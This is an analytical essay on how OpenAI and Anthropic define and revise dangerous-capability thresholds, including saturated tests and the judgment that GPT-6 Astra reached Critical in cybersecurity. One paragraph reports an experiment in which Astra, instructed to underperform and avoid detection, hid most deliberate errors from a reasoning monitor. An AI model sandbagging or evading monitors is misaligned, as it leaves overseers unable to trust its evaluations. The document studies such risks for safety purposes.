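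Anthropic gave up a safeguard by doing this. A company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong interest in finding it safe, and a score chosen beforehand makes it harder for the company to talk itself into that conclusion. OpenAI compromises by keeping the scores but letting the Safety Advisory Group weigh them against other evidence.

The thresholds have also kept changing. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

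### The zone of ambiguity

D1 concerns thresholds that misclassify a model. Developers had a somewhat different problem in biology, where they couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology, even though it wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

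Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" when it rewrote its policy in February. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a model was low. But passing these tests was not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic had looked for better evidence, including by supporting a large wet-lab trial, but the results were still ambiguous.

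Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, as OpenAI had done. That settles what the company itself should do, but Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would create agreement about the risks, so that evidence of a model crossing one could be used to help convince governments and other companies to act. It now concedes that its own uncertainty makes a weak case. Uncertainty about whether a model is safe may be a good reason for a developer to be careful, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that is more concerned about economic growth.

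Precaution also has drawbacks for users. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns new weapons rather than known ones. It still restricted access to some of the model's biological research abilities, though presumably most people who want those abilities have legitimate uses for them.

Test results since February have mostly widened the zone of ambiguity. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and found that it outscored every expert on tests of biological knowledge. The model also did well on agentic tasks, but SecureBio considered those results less conclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 on them notable. Anthropic still says it is hard to be fully confident about whether any model has reached its lower biology threshold, and as a precaution it has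 treated Mythos 5.1 and its recent predecessors as though they had.

### When every model passes

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated and that the test with unpublished protocols is getting close. It is considering retiring both, which are two of the three biology tests that Astra passed.

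Astra was still far from full marks on the unpublished protocols, but a test can stop being useful for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold long before models get everything right. On the virology test, Anthropic's last three strong models scored 0.55, 0.59 and 0.58. These scores leave a lot of room for improvement, but they are already far above the warning score, and future models will exceed it too unless they do much worse.

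Tests outside biology have saturated too. OpenAI has retired both of the tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because they had saturated, and Astra has already scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the replacements. Anthropic used to test its models on a set of automated AI research tasks, but didn't run them for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It still rates the risk from automated AI research as low, but says it is less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated.

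Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the others. It flags 9 dangerous models and 27 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% before the test. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, even though three out of four flagged models are harmless.

Now suppose the models improve until the test flags all of them. The flagged group then contains all 10 dangerous models and all 90 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is back to 10%, the base rate before testing. We therefore learn nothing from running the test, even though it now misses none of the dangerous models, where before it missed one.

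The example keeps the number of dangerous models fixed at 10 to make the arithmetic simple, but the improvements that let every model pass would probably make more of them dangerous. If 40 of the 100 were dangerous, a flagged model would have a 40% chance of being dangerous. The test would flag all 100 models in either case, so we could not determine from its results whether the chance was 10% or 40%.

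An obvious remedy is to raise the threshold score so that some models fall below it again. This works only if models' scores still differ and those differences are related to danger. OpenAI could justify its present thresholds by pointing to what experts achieve. Once models outperform experts, it is hard to say which higher score would mean that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help.

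### What a failed test can rule out

A good defence of these tests is that developers have been asking too much of them. A test that cannot prove that a model is dangerous may still show that it isn't, as long as models fail the test.

In the example, the test originally left 64 models unflagged, and only one of them was dangerous. An unflagged model therefore had about a 1.6% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%. Being flagged tripled the odds of danger, while being unflagged divided them by seven, so a flag was weak evidence of danger but the absence of one was fairly strong evidence of safety.

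Real danger tests may well be lopsided in the same way, because many of them measure something a person would need to cause the harm but that would not be enough on its own. Anthropic describes its tests of biological sequence design as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. If designing a new pathogen requires a certain skill, a model that lacks the skill cannot supply it, but an attacker whose model has the skill still faces every other obstacle.

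OpenAI's case that Astra is not at the Critical level in biology depends on this reasoning. It gave the model four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, and Astra fell short on every one:

- It scored 0.528 on predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would package properly, where the indicative score was 0.600.
- It scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, where the indicative score was 0.60.
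- A version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing scored 0.45 on predicting which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, where the indicative score was 0.75.
- The same version scored 12.58 on predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. Lower is better here, and the indicative score was 9.40.

CoBench, Anthropic's internal test, also seems better suited to ruling out a capability than to establishing one. It gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it takes Mythos 5.1's result as further evidence that the model could not replace them. Anthropic does not suggest that a score above 85% would show that a model could replace its research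 staff, and it would not.

How much these failures show depends on whether the tested skill is necessary. None of OpenAI's four tasks involves making anything dangerous, and someone might find a way to make a new weapon without any of these skills. The indicative scores are also uncertain. OpenAI describes them as preliminary and says they were hard to set for three of the tests. To set them, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, with some extra data for the test on viral evolution. A model that fails all four tests has been cleared only of this danger, and it might still be dangerous in ways the tests don't cover.

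The failure also has to be genuine. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would hide its abilities unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model did try to hide them.

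## Thresholds fixed by harms that have not yet happened

Present tests can miss dangers that nobody has described, so developers also set thresholds for harms that have never happened. According to D2, such a threshold fails in a different way if it depends on what complete knowledge would show, because nobody can apply it today. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written forward-looking thresholds and tried to apply them.

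### High and Critical

OpenAI's two capability levels look rather like the two horns of Hempel's dilemma. OpenAI defines High capabilities as ones that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical capabilities bring a meaningful risk of severe harm through a new kind of route, one with "no ready precedent".

OpenAI's Critical thresholds are fairly definite, even though they describe harms that have not yet happened. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the defenders don't yet know about. Nobody can list the zero-days a future model will find, but we could check whether a model had found one. Similarly, nobody can describe a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, but OpenAI can specify that it would have to be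 about as deadly and as easy to spread as the worst known agents.

H2 describes a worse position than OpenAI's. In Stoljar's example of the year 3027, we know that the final theory will mention F, G and H but have no idea what sort of properties they are. OpenAI knows what kind of thing it is looking for, though not the particular flaw or pathogen. It has also acted on a Critical threshold. Axios (2026) reported that it was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

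However, these thresholds cover only new examples of dangers that OpenAI has already thought of. A wholly unfamiliar kind of harm would fall outside both High and Critical. To include it, OpenAI would need a threshold like "any ability that turns out to enable a catastrophe", which nobody could apply (D2).

The match between OpenAI's levels and the two horns is imperfect in other ways too. A model can reach Critical in biology by making an already known agent, as long as it does all the work without a human. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement doesn't amplify an existing route to harm, because no AI system has yet caused a disaster by improving itself. OpenAI treats that level as a milestone on the way to Critical.

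### Why name a danger in advance

The best argument for looking ahead is that some safeguards take a long time to build. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the abilities that should trigger such safeguards "tripwires". A developer commits in advance to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if they are missing.

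Karnofsky reserves tripwires for dangers that are hard to guard against, because a developer can apply an easy safeguard as soon as a danger seems at all plausible. One difficult safeguard is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from a determined thief.

Suppose the security needed to prevent a model's theft takes 18 months to build, and the model becomes dangerous 12 months after the first clear warning signs. A company that waits for those signs before starting work will have to either pause development for six months or keep a dangerous model that somebody could steal. If it had named the dangerous capability and started work six months before the signs appeared, the security would have been ready on time.

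Karnofsky makes a similar argument about the definitions themselves. If companies had researched every part of their frameworks thoroughly before publishing them, he writes, "they could be waiting for years", and models would have kept improving in the meantime. He prefers educated guesses that companies refine as they learn.

He also tries to keep his guesses from being pure speculation. He mostly considers abilities that some humans already have, and asks what would happen if many people could use a copy of an expert who has them. Where a tripwire goes beyond human ability, he quantifies it. The potential damage must also be very large, for example a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, even after society has had time to respond. Fraud might fail this test, because banks could improve their detection after the first incidents.

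Each tripwire has a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still not be dangerous in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks that developers should then arguably assume there is a strong possibility that it is dangerous, and act accordingly.

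Karnofsky doesn't discuss Hempel, but one of his observations weakens D2. Companies' early thresholds were vague, but this did little harm while models were failing easy tests, because a weak model is below the threshold on almost any reading of it. So a developer can apply a vague threshold to clear cases. It becomes harder to apply as models approach the threshold, which is also when the developer most needs an answer.

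### The levels Anthropic left undefined

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each level. The company left the later levels largely undefined, but promised to define the tests for each one by the time it had developed models at the level below. This was a sensible response to the problem in D2, because Anthropic would only ever need to foresee the dangers of the next level.

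Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives as the reason that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The company would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The reason is fair, because moving one step at a time works only if dangers arrive in a predictable order, and a model might be close to automating AI research while it is still fairly weak in biology. In the same revision, Anthropic also added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two, so it wasn't just putting the work off. But the new commitment is much easier to keep, because Anthropic can honour it by looking at the list again and changing nothing. Outsiders could have caught it missing the old deadline.

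In February 2026, Anthropic also stopped listing the specific safeguards that future levels would need. It wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. This is close to what D2 predicts, and Anthropic had by then been working on the problem for more than two years.

### Three versions of one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best test of D2, because the harm it concerns has no precedent. If AI systems could do AI research, they might improve AI so quickly that all the other dangers developed before anyone was ready for them. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 and has rewritten it several times.

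Between February and July 2026, Anthropic kept the general description the same but repeatedly changed the rule for deciding when a model meets it. The description covers AI systems that could do all the work of the best large research teams, or "dramatically accelerate" it, in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This definition was short and easy to understand. But to apply it, Anthropic would have had to estimate a model's effect on an entire field, and it had not specified any observation that would show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

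Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, gave two ways to cross its threshold. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could become twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, if automation plausibly accounted for much of the doubling. The second test used something the company could observe, the pace of progress, and separated the effect of AI from the effects of hiring more people or buying more computers.

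In July, Anthropic added a condition to the second way. Progress must now be twice as fast as the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

### What doubling means

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, two years of progress happen in one, so the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

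Automated researchers might find better algorithms without getting chips any faster. If computing power still only tripled in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the rest, which means three years of algorithmic progress in one.

Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That is a large change in how the work gets done, but it doesn't measure how much faster the models are improving.

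The doubling is meant only as an early warning. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the gain it fears most, between a thousandfold and ten-billion-fold within a year. At the pace of ninefold a year, the smaller gain would take a little over three years and the larger about ten and a half.

### Progress that AI only keeps from slowing

Anthropic added the July condition to cover the case where AI offsets a slowdown in AI research. Suppose research is getting harder, so that the yearly gain would fall from ninefold to threefold without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, though an outside observer would see the same progress as before.

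The table compares this case with two others, assuming that the fastest pace without AI was ninefold a year.

| Yearly gain without AI | Yearly gain with AI | Twice the pace expected without AI? (April and July) | Twice the fastest past pace? (July only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 81× | Yes | Yes |
| 3× | 9× | Yes | No |
| 27× | 81× | No | Yes |

The April wording left unclear whether the threshold covers the middle case, in which progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI but people could disagree about whether the trend could lead to greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic decided that this case does not count. The company argues that if other causes keep slowing progress and AI keeps compensating, there may be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The threshold is meant to identify the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which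 better AI builds still better AI.

This is reasonable, but the balance might not last. If research stopped getting harder and the pace without AI returned to ninefold, the same doubling from AI would produce an 81-fold gain. The models would then have crossed the threshold without becoming more capable, which is odd for a capability threshold. This happens because the second way of crossing measures the pace of the whole field, not what a model can do.

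The July condition does have a practical advantage, because the past pace is on record. Nobody can observe how fast AI would now be improving without AI, and that pace gets harder to estimate as researchers rely on AI more. When progress would have slowed without AI, the past pace is harder to double than the pace without AI, so Anthropic can often establish, without estimating anything, that it hasn't crossed the threshold. It still needs the estimate in cases like the one in the last row, where progress would have sped up anyway, perhaps because of much larger data centres.

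### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI defines its High level by how much a model helps researchers. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. A company could reach this level without its models improving any faster, since the extra engineering might not remove the bottleneck in its research. Reaching it has fairly mild consequences, because OpenAI requires only stronger security controls.

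A model can reach Critical by meeting either of two indicators. OpenAI's leading indicator is that the model works as a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Its lagging indicator is that, for several months, the model causes improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of a new generation of models every four weeks.

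If "several months" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations before it could confirm the lagging indicator. By then its safeguards might be badly out of date. The leading indicator could come earlier, but OpenAI doesn't specify which research tasks the agent has to do better than humans, or by how much.

On Anthropic's example figures, five times the normal rate sustained for a year would be a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. That is well inside the range Anthropic fears most, whereas Anthropic's threshold of 81-fold is below that range. So Anthropic's acceleration test should give an earlier warning than OpenAI's lagging indicator. OpenAI's High level would probably come earlier than either.

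### The threshold for new weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and use weapons capable of causing harm "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

A model now crosses the threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model, the team could design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. (The comparison is with what the team could do using the best AI models of 2023.)

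The new wording is easier to picture and gives evaluators a definite person to compare the model with. It is broader in that the weapon now has to be only as bad as COVID-19, not far worse, but it covers fewer ways of helping. If a team already had one of the specialists and a model made the team ten times as fast, the old threshold would probably have covered this as significant help, as long as the weapon was bad enough. The new one does not seem to, because the model isn't replacing anyone. Mowshowitz accepts the replacement of experts as the main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

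Nobody has much evidence about how likely such an attack is. Anthropic's August estimates, as Mowshowitz summarises them, give each threat actor a 1–10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 for each actor, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors. The harm is now fairly clearly defined, but the highest estimate of its probability is still 400 times the lowest.

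### What Anthropic has concluded so far

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of July 15, including an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic concluded that its models could not replace its whole research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5 but well short of the 85% mark. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also thinks AI is speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two.

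Anthropic reached similar conclusions in later system cards. It judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 was also well below their level and, "with some uncertainty", short of the new-weapons threshold.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed some of this evidence in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it. Most of the tests had saturated, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

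METR's own testing had the same problem. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. By November, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

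So D2 is false as it stands if we read it as a claim about these thresholds. Anthropic and METR both applied the full-replacement test and got the same answer. They could do so because the models still lacked abilities that a research staff obviously needs, which makes this a fairly clear case of the kind Karnofsky describes. The acceleration test is harder to apply, because a company has to decide how much of its progress it owes to AI even when no model comes close to replacing its staff.

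### Sharpening or retreat

A company that rewrites a threshold may be describing the same danger more accurately, or it may be moving the threshold so that its models stay below it. The company will probably call the change a clarification either way. Anthropic described the April changes as "mostly clarificatory", though it acknowledged that some were substantive.

A revision sharpens a threshold if it settles cases that the old wording left open, and moves it if it reverses the answer in a case that was already clear. By this test, Anthropic moved its threshold for new weapons in both directions. A weapon about as bad as COVID-19 was clearly outside the old threshold and can now fall inside, while faster work by an existing expert team has probably moved from inside to outside.

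The July revision is harder to judge. AI that turns a threefold yearly gain into a ninefold one seems to "dramatically accelerate" the work of research teams, so Anthropic has excluded a case that its general description appears to include. But since February, Anthropic had given a runaway increase in the pace of AI progress as one of the policy's reasons for watching AI research, and steady progress is not a runaway increase, which makes the revision look more like sharpening.

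But the excluded case is close to the present one. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on the existing trend. We would expect the same steady progress and heavy use of AI if AI were making up for a slowdown. If Anthropic is right that AI has less than doubled its pace, its models would have been below the April threshold too, and the revision did not affect the result. Mowshowitz finds it hard to reconcile the smooth trend with how much AI seems to be speeding up the work. If Anthropic's estimate is too low, the July condition could have decided the result.

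Anthropic changed the weapons threshold on May 26 and published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, so it was presumably already testing those models when it made the change. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the results influenced the wording. The timing doesn't show that they did, since people also tend to notice unclear definitions when they work on a new model.

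Anthropic would also gain from a higher threshold. Once a model crosses the automated research threshold, the company must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on that model. If it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would have to delay its own work until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained.

Mowshowitz no longer takes thresholds literally. He expects a company to change its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it is technically below. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases so far. But he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they have come to think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count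 it.

A company could make its threshold revisions much easier to judge by applying both the old and new wording to its next few models. If the results always matched, the revision would not have reduced safety so far. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, outsiders would know exactly which decision the company had to justify.

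## Defining a capability by what it lets someone do

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity by breaking into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws. The threshold describes this result without mentioning any test, and we can understand it without complete knowledge of how computers fail. D3 allows only definitions based on present tests and known threats or definitions based on complete knowledge, so a threshold like this is a counterexample if developers can use it. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level.

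### One theory or a kind of theory

Stoljar's counterexample to H3 was impetus, a physical property that neither present nor ideal physics includes. In *Hempel's Dilemma*, Stoljar traces the problem to an ambiguity in "physical theory". The phrase can mean one particular theory, such as Einstein's theory of gravity, or a kind of theory that includes both Einstein's and Buridan's. When Hempel asked which physics we mean, he assumed we must mean a particular theory. But any particular theory will leave out some physical properties, so replacing present or ideal physics with another one won't help.

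We could try to fix the definition by counting as physical any property described by a theory that anybody ever formulates. Impetus would then be physical, because Buridan formulated a theory of it. Stoljar replies by imagining that Neanderthals had outlasted humans and never developed science. Nobody would have formulated a theory of mass, but mass would still have been a physical property. We could instead count any property that we can define in the vocabulary of present physics. That works only if present physics can express everything that any possible physics could, which is hard to believe.

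Stoljar does not discuss AI, but the Neanderthal example carries over to it. Suppose a dangerous capability is one that some present or future test picks out. If all testing stopped for good, no new capability would be dangerous by this definition, even one that let a model break into hospitals' computers.

If we define "physical" by a kind of theory, we still have to say which kind. Stoljar points out that the natural answer, theories about physical things, is circular, because we would have to know what physical things are before we could pick out the theories meant to define them.

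A threshold can avoid this circle by naming a kind of outcome, regardless of which test or method reveals it. We can recognise many outcomes without a theory of dangerous capabilities. For example, someone who knows nothing about AI can tell that a stranger has taken over their computer.

### The wording of April 2025

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its thresholds "concretely describe" what a model might do or help someone do. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions.

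Under the first, a "tool-augmented" model must be able to find zero-days and develop "functional" exploits for them (ways to attack through a flaw) "without human intervention". The exploits must be of "all severity levels" and target "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A hardened system has extra protection against attack, added by its makers.) Under the second, the model must be able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

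Neither condition includes a benchmark, score or product name. OpenAI left evaluators to work out later how to tell whether a model had met either one.

### The evidence about Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company now believed Astra met the threshold.

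The most striking score came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark made from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description of the bug and the developers' later fix, and it has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It can earn partial credit for 16 achievements, and it gets full credit if it runs its own commands on the target. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. Astra must therefore have succeeded on all 41 flaws in at least one of its five attempts at each.

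This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench supplies known ones. OpenAI also suspected contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes a test's answers or something close to them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that one to take control. Such recall could help an attacker, since many people run old software, but it doesn't show that a model can find flaws nobody knows about.

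OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with much less output. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks, although the test was about known flaws.

Those two zero-days show why it matters how a developer defines the danger. Under a threshold that describes an outcome, a new zero-day is evidence wherever it turns up, but these two would not have counted if the threshold had been only a score on this test. Another benchmark that OpenAI used, ExploitGym, gives no credit to a model that breaks in through an unrelated flaw instead of the intended one. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but it means a model could lose points for doing something more dangerous than the task required.

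The most direct evidence came from long laboratory trials on a widely used browser and operating system. To apply the phrase "without human intervention", OpenAI let its experts supervise the trials for safety and check the results, but not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

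### Whether OpenAI moved the threshold

OpenAI was rewriting its framework while it tested Astra, so it could have changed the definition to suit the result. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI then wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it "will evolve" the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a document written mostly in 2023.

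But the definition stayed the same. In its statements of August 7 and September 1, and in the system card of September 3, OpenAI used the April 2025 wording for both conditions, except that it left "tool-augmented" out of the first. The omission makes no difference here, because OpenAI tested Astra with tools. OpenAI also used the 2025 wording for the highest cybersecurity tier in its 2026 framework for legal compliance. The changes it described in August were mostly to safeguards, such as how it monitors and isolates models during training.

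OpenAI's summaries for general readers are a little looser. Both *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with the model two days later, describe Astra as able to attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is easier to satisfy than "without human intervention", because a person could step in occasionally without guiding each step. In the browser trial, people did step in once, to send Astra on to the public release. It seems fair to overlook this because they gave no help with the attack itself, but doing so is a judgment call.

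OpenAI had a definition ready in advance, but in 2025 it had not yet specified the safeguards a Critical model would need. It worked out much of this in the summer of 2026, when Astra already existed. In the meantime, it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

### What Astra does to D3

Astra is good evidence that D3 is false. OpenAI could apply a description of the threshold that was 16 months old because security researchers already understood its main terms. They knew what a zero-day was, and they could recognise one they had never seen by running the attack and checking whether it worked. OpenAI did not define the threshold by the tests that existed in April 2025. The test it built from recent flaws could not have existed then, because those flaws became public more than a year later. OpenAI also did not wait for complete knowledge, since it still doesn't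 know every way a model could damage computer systems.

A defender of D3 could reply that the description still depends on present knowledge, because "zero-day" and "exploit" are concepts from today's computer security. That is true, but D1's trouble comes from relying on particular tests and threats, and a concept can cover cases nobody has listed.

Concepts can go out of date too. If a company lets an AI agent run its systems, an attacker might talk the agent into handing over control without using a software flaw in the usual sense. The first condition might not cover this, but the second probably would, because it covers any new strategy against a hardened target. So a more general description of the outcome can still apply after more changes in method.

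OpenAI could also produce the outcome safely, by letting Astra break into a real browser in a laboratory. Its evaluators can't let a model help someone make a new pathogen, so OpenAI relied on four prediction tests to judge whether Astra was at Critical in biology. Defining a danger by its outcome makes it clearer what the proxies are supposed to stand in for, but evaluators still need them.

### "Many" and "hardened"

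OpenAI also had Astra tested by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. One of Irregular's tests, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular does not plant any flaws in them, so a model has to find its own way in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the share of challenges that each model solved:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
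|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it added that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

Both companies could be right, although their conclusions seem to conflict because OpenAI's threshold requires hardened targets. OpenAI gave Astra access to the web and up to 64 subagents in its trials, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than "hardened". In one of Irregular's examples, Astra attacked a browser engine with the browser's sandbox turned off. A sandbox limits what an attacker can reach after getting in. In OpenAI's trial, Astra got past the sandbox as well.

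There is no agreed point at which a system becomes hardened. The table suggests that human judgment may be a poor way to choose one, because the systems that look well defended to a person may not be the hardest for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on the challenges Irregular had predicted would be hard than on those predicted to be easy, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

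"Many" is just as vague. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model had found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws. Since the ability to find unknown flaws in real software does not separate Critical from High, the difference has to come from how many systems a model can break into and how well defended they are.

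FrontierCyber isn't a fair sample of hardened critical systems. If it were, and "many" meant a tenth of such systems, both models would have reached Critical. If "many" meant a third, only Astra would have, and if it meant half, neither would have.

OpenAI's own long trials covered only one browser and one operating system. Neither is a military or industrial system, the kinds the framework mentions when it explains how such attacks could lead to catastrophe. OpenAI presumably reasoned that browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, so a model that can break into them can break into a lot else. That inference is sensible, but whoever applies the threshold has to make it themselves.

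The wording caused less concern when no model was near the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, called the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" but complained only that the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high".

OpenAI chose the reading that required stronger safeguards, but a company that badly wanted to release its model could have used the same wording and the same results to reach the opposite conclusion. It could have cited Irregular's report, the small number of systems in its own trials, and the missing protections in the first browser test.

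A developer could leave less to interpretation by requiring, for example, that a model break into three of the five most widely used browsers and operating systems, each in its current public release with the default protections on. This threshold would still describe a kind of target, so it wouldn't go out of date when the products changed. However, it would miss a model that could shut down power stations but not break into those products. A more precise threshold is easier to apply consistently, but it brings back some of the errors in D1.

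### "Novel" and "comparable to"

The second condition requires "novel" strategies, but it is unclear how new they must be. If a strategy is novel only when no attacker has ever done anything similar, some very destructive attacks won't count. If any attack that uses a new zero-day is novel, as OpenAI suggests when it explains the risk, then the second condition overlaps heavily with the first. OpenAI did not have to settle this for Astra, because meeting either condition is enough and its main evidence concerned the first.

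OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology relies on a comparison. A new threat would count, for example, if it were "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent". Class A is the group of agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considers most dangerous.

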